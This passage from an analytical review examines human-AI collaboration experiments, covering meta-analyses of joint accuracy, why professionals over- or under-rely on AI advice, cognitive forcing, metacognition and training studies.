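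In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 crowdworkers and gave each of them 30 items from one task, which took about 15 minutes. One group worked alone, another saw a simulated AI's answers, and a third saw those answers along with warnings about the kinds of item the AI often got wrong. The AI was right on 95% of ordinary items but on only 40% and 20% of items in two difficult categories. Its overall accuracy was 73%, though participants were told it was 90%.

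The joint scores of 69% and 90% appear to come from the group that received warnings. Cabrera and colleagues found significant gains over people alone only in that group, about 14 points for reviews and 8 for birds. Showing people the AI's answers without warnings did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any task. On photographs of two similar woodpeckers, where the AI was usually wrong, people who saw only its answers did worse than people with no AI, but those who also saw a warning did not.

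For hotel reviews, the warnings did not help people judge the reviews they described. People learned, for instance, that the AI was unreliable on very short reviews, but apparently could not tell whether to overrule it. They improved mainly by accepting its answers on the other reviews. So in this experiment, the warnings led people to correct the AI only where they could do the task themselves, and people who could do the task still needed the warnings to beat both scores.

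Vaccaro and colleagues leave out the result of a third task, classifying satellite images. People alone were right about 90% of the time, far more often than the AI, but neither the AI's answers nor the warnings significantly improved their overall accuracy. Being better than the AI was not enough for people to benefit from its help, perhaps because they had little room to improve. However, with only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

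### Dividing the work and discussing it

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. This leaves little variation in organisational design to analyse. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance:

- Lee and colleagues (2021) had physical therapists give feedback on an AI's analysis of a patient, after which the AI made the assessment. Accuracy was 93%, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone.
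- Hemmer and colleagues (2023) built a model that classified an image itself when it expected to do so more reliably than a person, and otherwise passed it on. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 67% for people and 75% for the AI.
- Lai and colleagues (2022) had people edit summaries that an AI had drafted. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for people alone and 4.7 for the AI.

All three experiments go against the pattern for relative ability. There was synergy in the two where the AI was better alone, and none in the one where people were better. Their pooled synergy is 0.22, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to tell whether the true effect is positive or negative.

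The evidence from 2026 is somewhat stronger. In AutoAnalysis, dividing the work was associated with more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no true difference. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many moderators without adjusting for the number of tests, and the synergy result would not be statistically significant after a standard adjustment for even two tests. Researchers may also divide work mainly when a task separates easily into parts, in which case the type of task may explain some of the difference.

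Conversation may be another way to improve joint performance without changing the people or the AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 11,008 answers by 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4o 71%. Talking to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, enough for the pair to beat the model alone. They achieved this synergy even though the AI was clearly better than the people using it. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone.

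Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received AI advice and explanations but could not reply. There, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. The contrast suggests discussion helps people catch or repair the AI's errors. But the two datasets differ in their questions, participants and AI systems, so comparing them is not a controlled test of conversation. A conversation also gives the model more chances to get the answer right, so some of the benefit might be available without a person. Current models are well ahead of GPT-4o and would leave people less room to improve on these questions.

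### What the averages cannot show

The moderator results are only correlations, and the features of people, tasks and processes behind them overlap across experiments. The results also vary widely. I², which estimates the share of variation between results that is due to real differences instead of chance, exceeds 90% for augmentation and synergy in both meta-analyses. Of the 315 effect sizes for decision accuracy in the 2024 meta-analysis, 140 showed at least some synergy, although the average was negative. A bank therefore can't use the average to predict how its own officers would perform with its own model.

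Most of the experiments also differ greatly from working life. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study lasted a single session, with a median of 30 cases, no practice and no outcome feedback. The few studies that gave feedback tended to report higher synergy. Participants in a typical study can't spend months learning how the AI tends to behave, and they have no manager, sales target or rule about overrides to influence them. These experiments can inform a choice between two screen designs, but they provide almost no evidence about incentives or responsibility within an organisation.

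Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the 2024 paper, a referee objects that hospitals and courts keep people involved mainly to guard against rare but serious errors, which barely affect an average. Vaccaro and colleagues accept in the published paper that a person who prevents such errors may be worth keeping even if the AI is more accurate overall. Their data cannot show whether people prevent them, because an experiment with 30 cases per person will seldom include a one-in-a-thousand failure.

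AutoAnalysis is also limited because AI agents did nearly all the work. They began with 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts, and included 420 after looking at full papers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. A second AI, from a different developer, agreed with 90% of the first decisions and 83% of the later ones, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. Finding no errors in 30 papers is reassuring, but it is compatible with errors in up to about one paper in ten. The two AI systems may also make the same mistakes, as a person and an AI can.

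### When AI outperforms people on more tasks

The 2024 average depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose. The AI did better than people in 249 of the 370 comparisons. If synergy stayed at −0.54 where the AI did better and 0.46 where people did, the average would be positive with the AI doing better in fewer than about 46% of comparisons. It would fall towards −0.54 as that share rose to 100%.

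The yearly figures from the 2024 meta-analysis need the same caution. Synergy rose from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a possible sign of progress. But between 2020 and 2022, augmentation fell only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.58, while the joint result went from 0.21 below the AI alone to 0.82 above it. This suggests that the later experiments used AI that was weaker relative to people, not that researchers had found better ways to combine the two.

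Physicians may gain little from using an AI that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports a later finding by Brodeur and colleagues that a newer reasoning model outperforms physicians on several tests, including some with real emergency cases.

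*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which the benefit of AI advice equals the value of the new information it contains minus the loss from using it badly. The paper focuses on one kind of misuse, correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know and so count shared evidence twice.

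An invented example, calculated from their model, shows the effect. A person estimates a number from 10 equally informative clues. The AI has 20 clues before an upgrade and 40 after it, and the person already knows a fifth of the AI's clues in each case. The table gives the expected squared error, so lower is better.

| | AI has 20 clues, 4 shared | AI has 40 clues, 8 shared |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.100 | 0.100 |
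| AI alone | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| Both, counting shared clues twice | 0.042 | 0.026 |
| Both, counting each clue once | 0.038 | 0.024 |

The upgrade makes the joint estimate more accurate but ends the synergy. The person still has two clues the AI lacks, but their value no longer makes up for the double counting. Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone will eventually do best if it keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. If people combined the evidence perfectly, they would add something whenever they knew something the AI did not.

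The conclusion also depends on the AI getting most of the person's information. In this model, if more than half of the person's clues are never available to the AI, the joint estimate stays better than the AI's own, however many other clues the AI gains. A loan officer who learns important facts only by talking to applicants might be in that position, while a radiologist looking at the same scan as the AI probably is not.

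*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the 2024 meta-analysis. It concludes that where AI is already stronger at decisions that can be checked, people have repeatedly made the result worse unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration. The finding that people make the result worse is well supported, at least in comparison with the AI alone. There is much less evidence for the exception for deliberate design, mainly a few experiments with divided work and the uncorrected association in AutoAnalysis.

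When an organisation cannot let the AI decide alone for legal or ethical reasons, Vaccaro and colleagues consider augmentation the appropriate measure, because the realistic alternative is a person without AI. By that measure, people gained the most in experiments where the AI alone performed better than they did alone.

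## Why people follow wrong AI advice and reject right advice

Computers misled experienced professionals well before the current generation of AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites 2004 research in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases. The radiologists in the knee MRI study mostly made the opposite mistake, keeping their own wrong answers when the AI was right. Different psychological causes push people towards the machine's answer or their own.

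### The effort of checking

Checking advice takes time and concentration, so people are tempted to accept an answer that is probably right. This leads to over-reliance, especially when checking is hard. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations of the AI's answers reduced over-reliance only when checking an answer took less effort than working it out alone. For example, a loan officer can quickly check whether an explanation states an applicant's income correctly, but checking a prediction that the applicant will repay takes about as much work as assessing the loan from scratch.

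Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that a better AI can make the problem worse. In the paper's model, a recruiter decides whether to interview a candidate. A correct decision is worth 1, and careful checking costs C but always reveals whether the candidate is good. If the AI's output leaves the recruiter with a probability p that the candidate is good, checking pays only when

C < p < 1 − C.

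Suppose C is 0.1. A recruiter who is 85% sure after seeing the AI's output will check and always decide correctly. If a better AI leaves them 95% sure, they will not check, and 5% of those decisions will be wrong.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that checks never fail. In Dell'Acqua's own experiment, recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time. Someone choosing between a judgement that accurate and an AI that is right 85% of the time should follow the AI. Dell'Acqua acknowledges the simplification but expects the same tension in a more realistic model.

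### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so the correct answers were known. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three systems that differed in accuracy. Those with AI knew how accurate their system was and practised with it first. The table shows estimates for the 32 applications that counted.

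| | No AI | AI right about 75% of the time | AI right about 85% of the time | AI right over 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the 85% AI made worse assessments than those with the 75% AI because they paid less attention. The evidence for worse assessments is weak. The difference in correct decisions is one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point score that also reflected recruiters' confidence, the gap was about 0.2 points and borderline statistically significant. The evidence that recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each application is much clearer, but those with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI. It would therefore be more accurate to say that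 the weaker AI made recruiters work harder than that the stronger AI made them less attentive.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have done better by never overruling it. They scored 74%, so in every 100 applications they overruled the AI wrongly about 11 more times than rightly. Their main error was therefore relying on the AI too little. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost never wrong rejected about 15% of its recommendations. Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, partly because the instructions described the two systems in different words as well as different numbers.

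The table's 53% figure for how often recruiters followed the AI is hard to reconcile with the other figures. The AI was right 75% of the time, and so were the recruiters using it. If they followed it in only 53% of decisions, they would have had to catch about 24 of its 25 mistakes in every 100 applications, which is implausible for people who misjudged 28% of applications on their own.

The experiment also doesn't show what happens when errors are rare, because an AI that is right 85% of the time still fails on about one application in seven. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, the economist Gérard Cachon argues that employees put less effort into reviewing a very accurate AI because they expect to find nothing. Someone who reviews 50 decisions a day will see an error about five times a day if the AI fails once in ten cases, but only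 about once a month if it fails once in a thousand. Putting in less effort is then a reasoned choice, but attention can also drift unintentionally. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* warns that professional norms alone will not keep people attentive when errors are rare, which makes pay and other incentives important.

### Answers that look right

Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgement close to an answer already seen. If the AI's answer comes first and is wrong, anchoring produces over-reliance. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* cites a 2003 study in which physicians read electrocardiograms more accurately when computer advice was right, but far less accurately than they did unaided when it was wrong. The wrong advice must have replaced correct diagnoses they would have made alone. Either anchoring or a failure to check the advice would explain this.

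A convincing explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive and often does little to expose the error. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. By contrast, Lu's loan evaluators made better decisions about when to override the algorithm once they could see its reasons. Perhaps those reasons were easier to check because the evaluators could compare them with what they knew about the borrower.

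*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) used a trivia tournament to examine what makes an answer convincing, with 23 experienced players in nine teams. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave its final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, a randomly chosen AI answer 59% and the final answers 82%. This is synergy, because the final answers were more accurate than either the teams' first answers or a randomly chosen AI answer. However, the AI systems used models such as GPT-4.1, which newer ones have since overtaken, and the question writers deliberately targeted weaknesses of both people and AI.

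Gor and colleagues then looked at which features of an explanation predicted that its answer was right and which predicted that a team would choose it. Signs that the AI had understood the question and reasoned coherently, as rated by a language model, were among the best predictors of a right answer. Teams' choices were more closely related to surface features, such as quotations and shared words. Citing specific evidence from the question predicted both. These are correlations, so they do not prove that quotations persuaded anyone. But if people judge answers this way, they will accept some wrong answers with polished explanations and reject some right ones with clumsy ones.

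The AI systems' confidence scores were also unreliable. Teams that used them to choose between conflicting answers chose correctly only about half the time.

### Holding on to one's own answer

Gor and colleagues measured both under-reliance and over-reliance on AI. Teams under-relied in 3.9% of 998 cases, keeping their initial wrong answer when at least one AI had produced the right one. They over-relied in 1.7% of 666 cases, giving up a right answer. Gor and colleagues conclude that teams were somewhat too cautious about AI.

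Teams kept a wrong answer 16.9% of the time when they felt confident and 1.1% when unsure. Agreement from an AI mattered even more than confidence. In 31 cases, one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team while the other gave the right one. The team kept its answer in 20 of these cases, which make up about half of all the missed opportunities in the study. Gor and colleagues attribute them to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

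Over-reliance was more common than the 1.7% figure suggests. In 604 of the 666 cases, at least one AI agreed with the team's right answer, so the team had little reason to abandon it. When neither AI agreed, teams gave up a right answer in 8 of 62 cases (12.9%), but they kept a wrong answer in only 2.0% of cases where neither AI supported it. So when both AI systems contradicted them, these teams were more likely to be misled than to miss good advice. The sample of 62 cases is small, but it casts doubt on the conclusion that teams were generally too cautious.

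The players still accepted good advice far more readily than the clinicians in the seven earlier studies. One likely reason is that people can often recognise a right trivia answer that they could not recall, which makes the advice easy to check. The players also usually knew when they were guessing. They were unsure in 820 of the 998 cases where advice could have helped them.

People may also reject good advice because they have seen the AI fail, a reaction called algorithm aversion. In another part of the tournament, the AI systems could answer without human approval, but teams could mute them for the rest of the game. One system answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. With hindsight, 73% of muting decisions came too late, after teams had tolerated a weak AI, and 18% came too early, when the AI was still useful.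 The early decisions were further off, missing the best moment by almost ten questions on average in a game with 20 such questions.

### Radiologists who counted evidence twice

People can also go wrong by combining the AI's advice badly with what they know. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information and others with the AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history or both. Many of the conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

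The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, their own assessments moved about 18% closer to those estimates, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%.

On average, the gains and losses from the AI's help cancelled out. The help improved radiologists' accuracy when the AI gave a confident estimate that a disease was absent, and reduced it when the estimate was uncertain. It also made radiologists more accurate if they would otherwise have been unsure, and less accurate if they were already confident that a patient was healthy.

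To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues express probabilities as log odds, the logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. They model the radiologist's final estimate as

final log odds = b × evidence from the AI + d × the radiologist's own log odds.

Someone who combined the information perfectly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and their own view (d), and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to them. In the best-fitting model, b is 0.26 and d is 0.88. The radiologists under-relied on the AI, giving its evidence less than a third of the weight they gave their own view.

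However, giving new evidence too little weight can't by itself explain why the AI's help sometimes did harm. A radiologist who did this would still move in the right direction, just not far enough. The best-fitting model therefore also includes the double counting that Amin and colleagues describe in theory. In this model, radiologists count evidence in the X-ray twice when both they and the AI have used it.

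Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition and an X-ray shows a faint shadow, which the radiologist has already taken into account. The AI, using the same shadow, estimates a 30% chance of disease. Because 30% is well above 10%, the radiologist treats it as new evidence and raises their estimate. In the experiment, radiologists similarly raised their estimates on average when the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, whereas the model of perfect combination would have lowered them. Counting the same evidence twice pushes people towards an AI estimate that tells them little, so the same radiologist can rely too little on the AI in one case and too much in another.

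Distrust is an unlikely explanation, because only 16% of the participants thought that the AI was inaccurate. Fear of being sued doesn't fit either, because it might make radiologists willing to raise an estimate but not to lower one, and they did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that disease was absent. However, the exact weights depend on statistical assumptions, and Agarwal and colleagues had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. The weights also describe typical behaviour, and 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI's help.

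If double counting is the problem, a more accurate AI does not always improve joint results. Moehring, quoted by Wharton Human AI Research, suggests that a slightly weaker AI could improve them if it drew on information that the person did not already have. Dell'Acqua, by contrast, argues that a weaker AI helps by keeping people alert.

### A failing AI that few physicians noticed

A person might judge individual cases reasonably well and still not notice that an AI system has got worse. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, tested this with 48 physicians who classified heart sounds. According to the summary in *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), the researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from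 about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

The physicians did reject some of the AI's advice. In the last block that advice was always wrong, so they had to reject it each time they answered correctly. Yet most did not conclude from these disagreements that the system had failed, possibly because a disagreement does not show who is wrong. A physician who has seen an AI perform well may assume that later disagreements are their own mistakes, particularly without feedback on outcomes.

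The AI's influence may not explain all of the fall in accuracy, because the researchers also mismatched the audio and visual cues in the last block, which could have made the task harder. Neely notes that 38% of the participants were still in training, and that the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. A slower decline in the AI's performance might be harder to notice, but it would also give people more time to spot a pattern.

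### Does answering first help?

Cognitive forcing techniques interrupt quick acceptance of advice, for example by making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Committing first should prevent people from anchoring on the AI's answer, and it makes them do some of the work they would otherwise skip.

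*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) provided early evidence that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance significantly more than explanations do. It helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking (those with a high "need for cognition"). However, people tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it.

In the heart-sound study, one group of physicians formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer. According to Neely, this did not improve their performance. In the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing techniques also failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations when 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Other kinds of remedy have a mixed record. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to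 Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and classified the interventions' effect on appropriate reliance as positive in seven, negative in five and absent or unclear in six.

Buçinca and colleagues found less over-reliance in 2021, while the 2026 heart-sound figures are for accuracy, and this difference may explain part of the contrast. People who commit to an answer before seeing the advice may become less willing to accept any advice, right or wrong, so a fall in over-reliance need not make them more accurate. The clinicians in the seven earlier studies, who also answered first, often rejected right advice. But this cannot explain the last block of the heart-sound study, where the AI was always wrong. There was no right advice to reject, so a technique that reduced over-reliance should have improved accuracy.

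Alternatively, answering first may help only people who can often reach the right answer alone. A physician whose first answer is wrong gains nothing from committing to it. If the AI then gives the same wrong answer, the agreement may reinforce the mistake, as it did for the trivia teams. Someone who has not yet committed to an answer may find it easier to reconsider when the sound does not fit the AI's advice.

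The AI's earlier accuracy may also matter. According to *AI Watchdog*, the evidence for cognitive forcing comes from one-off decisions, whereas these physicians worked through a series of blocks that began with a reliable AI. They may have learned to trust it then and kept trusting it after it became less accurate. The 13-point gap between the two groups could also be due to chance, because an estimate based on only 48 physicians is imprecise.

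Another group that classified the same heart sounds without AI would help to separate these explanations. If that group also scored about 52% in the last block, the physicians who answered first would have been performing at their own level of skill. If it scored much higher, those physicians must have abandoned correct answers for the AI's wrong ones.

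## How far expertise and training improve joint judgement

The physicians in the heart-sound study may have lacked the skill to recognise the AI's mistakes. If so, more skilled physicians would have done better with the same AI and the same instructions. The main argument for individual skill is that an organisation gains little by requiring someone to look at every AI answer if that person cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one.

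How well reviewers must tell them apart depends on the AI. To beat it, they must meet the condition of human correction and overrule it rightly more often than wrongly, which means

c / s > a / (1 − a),

where c is the share of the AI's wrong answers that they correct, s is the share of its right answers that they spoil, and a is the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 70% of the time, reviewers must be more than 2.3 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 90% they must be more than nine times as likely, and at 99% more than 99 times. A better AI therefore takes more skill to improve on.

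Reviewers may have three different skills: knowledge of the subject, knowledge of how AI systems tend to fail, and metacognition, which is the ability to tell when their own judgement is reliable.

### Knowing the subject

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table gives the ratio c / s, calculated from the reported percentages.

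| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 1.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 1.3 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 2.6 |

The AI was right on 70% of the later 40 mammograms, so radiologists could beat its accuracy only if they were more than 2.3 times as likely to correct a wrong suggestion as to reject a right one. Only the very experienced group met that threshold, by a small margin. The inexperienced radiologists were about equally likely to do either, so they showed no ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

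In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, the three experience groups scored within three percentage points of each other when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the gap between the most and least experienced was 26 points, although even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time. A hospital that looked only at cases where the AI was right would miss this gap. The groups were small, and the researchers could not assign experience at random. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than others do.

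Skill at a task seems to matter less when the AI can supply the missing knowledge. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that solo ability mattered about half as much when people could consult a chatbot. In their model, a difference in ability that raises someone's chance of a right answer from 50% to 73% when they work alone raises it only from 50% to 61% with AI. Part of this is a ceiling effect, because the strongest participants had little room to improve. But the contrast with the mammograms makes sense, because a correct AI can provide knowledge that people lack, while they need knowledge of their own to reject its wrong answers.

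### Knowing when one's own judgement is reliable

In an invented example of how researchers measure metacognition, two loan officers each judge 20 applications. Each is 90% sure of ten decisions and 50% sure of the other ten.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right when 90% sure | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Right when 50% sure | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Right overall | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Average confidence | 70% | 70% |

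One measure is calibration, or how closely confidence matches accuracy. Both officers average 70% confidence and 70% accuracy, so they look perfectly calibrated if researchers compare only the averages. But when researchers compare confidence with accuracy at each confidence level, they find that only A is well calibrated.

Another measure is sensitivity, meaning whether someone is more confident when right than when wrong. Researchers usually express it as the area under a curve (AUC). This is the chance that an officer was more confident in a randomly chosen right decision than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.74 for A and 0.5 for B, so B's confidence predicts whether a decision is right no better than chance.

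How well an officer's confidence tracks their accuracy matters once an AI is involved. Suppose a model is also right on 14 of the 20 applications, seven of the ten an officer is sure about and seven of the ten they are unsure about. Both officers keep their own answer when sure and take the model's when unsure. Officer A then gets 9 + 7 = 16 right, which is synergy, while Officer B gets 7 + 7 = 14, no better than before. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* links human correction of AI to this sensitivity, but notes that correction takes more than knowing how confident to be.

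Real people seem to fall somewhere between the two officers. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people answer 20 questions from the US law school admission test with help from GPT-4o. The average AUC was 0.62. Participants rated their confidence at 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. On average, they answered 13.0 questions correctly but believed they had got 16.5 right. An earlier sample without AI averaged 9.5 correct answers, and GPT-4o alone scored 13.7.

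In a second experiment with 452 people, Fernandes and colleagues promised extra pay for accurate estimates. Participants with AI overestimated their scores by 3.8 points and those without it by 3.9, so people overrated themselves on these questions whether or not they used AI. The title of Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* nevertheless attributes the earlier overestimate to AI. AI use did not correct the habit, perhaps because users had few opportunities to discover a mistake. According to Aalto University, most rarely sent more than one prompt per question.

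Some evidence suggests that people with better metacognition gain more from AI, but it is fragile. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed data on the 227 radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues. Among radiologists with similar unaided accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy improved more with AI, by about 0.5 percentage points for each standard deviation of calibration. The average improvement was also 0.5 points, from 90.1% to 90.6%, so the association is large relative to the AI's benefit but tiny in absolute terms.

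This analysis compares averages, so it would not separate officers A and B. When Martin compared confidence with accuracy level by level, the association was smaller and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.24). Still, Martin notes that Caplin and colleagues found the same pattern when online participants judged whether people in photographs were over 21. In both studies, less accurate people also gained more from AI.

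When the AI is much more accurate than the person, good metacognition mostly means deferring more often. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) simulates what would have happened if people working with GPT-4o had settled disagreements with it by a rule based on their own confidence and the AI's accuracy on the question. Their accuracy would have risen from 85.1% to 87.7%, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. Under the rule, they would have followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, up from the actual 70%. The rule doesn't use the content of the AI's answer, so a person who can read and check that answer might do better.

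### Knowing how AI systems fail

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives a theoretical account of the value of knowing where an AI is unreliable. Someone who hands every task to the AI gains from the tasks it does well and loses from those it does badly. If they can recognise the tasks it does badly, they can withhold them, and the value of that knowledge is the loss they avoid. This value is greatest when the AI's weak areas take little effort to recognise, and it shrinks as the AI becomes more reliable.

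In practice, this knowledge is hard to separate from a broader knack for working with AI, which Riedl and Weidmann estimate as a separate ability. Their participants typically answered three questions alone and then nine with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. The correlation between ability alone and ability with AI was 0.34, so one predicted only about 12% of the variation in the other. Among participants who answered six questions alone, which made their solo ability easier to measure, the correlation was 0.64 and the share about 41%. The two abilities seem to be distinct, but it is unclear how distinct.

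Riedl and Weidmann used language models to rate participants' messages for signs that the writer had considered what information the AI had and what else it needed. People with higher ratings got better responses from the AI and answered more questions correctly with it, but did not reliably do better alone. The same person also got better responses on questions where they showed more of this behaviour than usual. This is encouraging for training because the behaviour seems to be more a habit than a fixed talent. However, a clear prompt may produce a good response whatever its writer was thinking, and Riedl and Weidmann do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

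People can also score well with AI simply by deferring to it. On some tasks in the older dataset of one-way advice that Riedl and Weidmann analysed, participants differed nearly as much in how readily they followed the AI as in their judgement. Someone who always follows a good AI will score well until the AI gets worse. A bank that picked reviewers by their results with a reliable model could end up with the people least likely to notice when the model fails.

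Self-rated AI literacy is a poor substitute for a test. In the first experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, participants who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more (a correlation of 0.21) and did no better on the questions. The correlation is small and may only reflect that some people rate themselves highly on everything. Trust in the tool may also matter. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

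### What training has achieved

In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a rare randomised test of training in AI use, with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). They published the results in *Organization Science* in 2026 as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. About half of the consultants worked on a task designed to be beyond GPT-4, then the most capable model available. They had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They were given a spreadsheet that seemed to contain everything they needed, and interview notes with details that changed the answer. Some consultants worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it effectively.

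| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time in minutes | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants with extra instruction did worst. The gap between the two GPT-4 groups was significant only at the 10% level, so it could be due to chance, but there is no sign that instruction helped. On a separate set of tasks that GPT-4 could do well, instruction slightly improved the quality of consultants' work. Instruction may have taught people to get more out of GPT-4 and made them quicker to rely on it, whether or not it suited the task, which would fit the shorter working time.

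The coherence scores came from graders who did not know the right answer and who preferred arguments written with AI even when the recommendation was wrong. Wrong recommendations from the GPT-4 groups scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than wrong ones written without AI. That would put them above the average correct recommendation from consultants who worked alone, so a manager who reviewed these reports for clarity would have been drawn to the wrong ones.

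These results come from a single task and a model that newer ones have long overtaken, so we can infer little about consultants today from the percentages. The finding about instruction is also limited, because the materials covered how to use GPT-4 effectively, and a course on where it goes wrong might have had a different effect. Cabrera and colleagues did warn their crowdworkers about specific AI failures, and the warnings helped those who could do the task.

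*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a newer trial, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered critical evaluation, and they could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who saw the unaltered recommendations. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If it arose entirely in the three cases with planted errors, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

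Training did not make these physicians immune to bad advice. But the trial cannot show whether training helped, because every physician had it, and bad advice might have lowered untrained physicians' scores more. The trial also had no group without AI. The physicians who scored 84.9% had the benefit of good advice, so part of the gap may come from losing that help and only part from abandoning a correct diagnosis because of bad advice.

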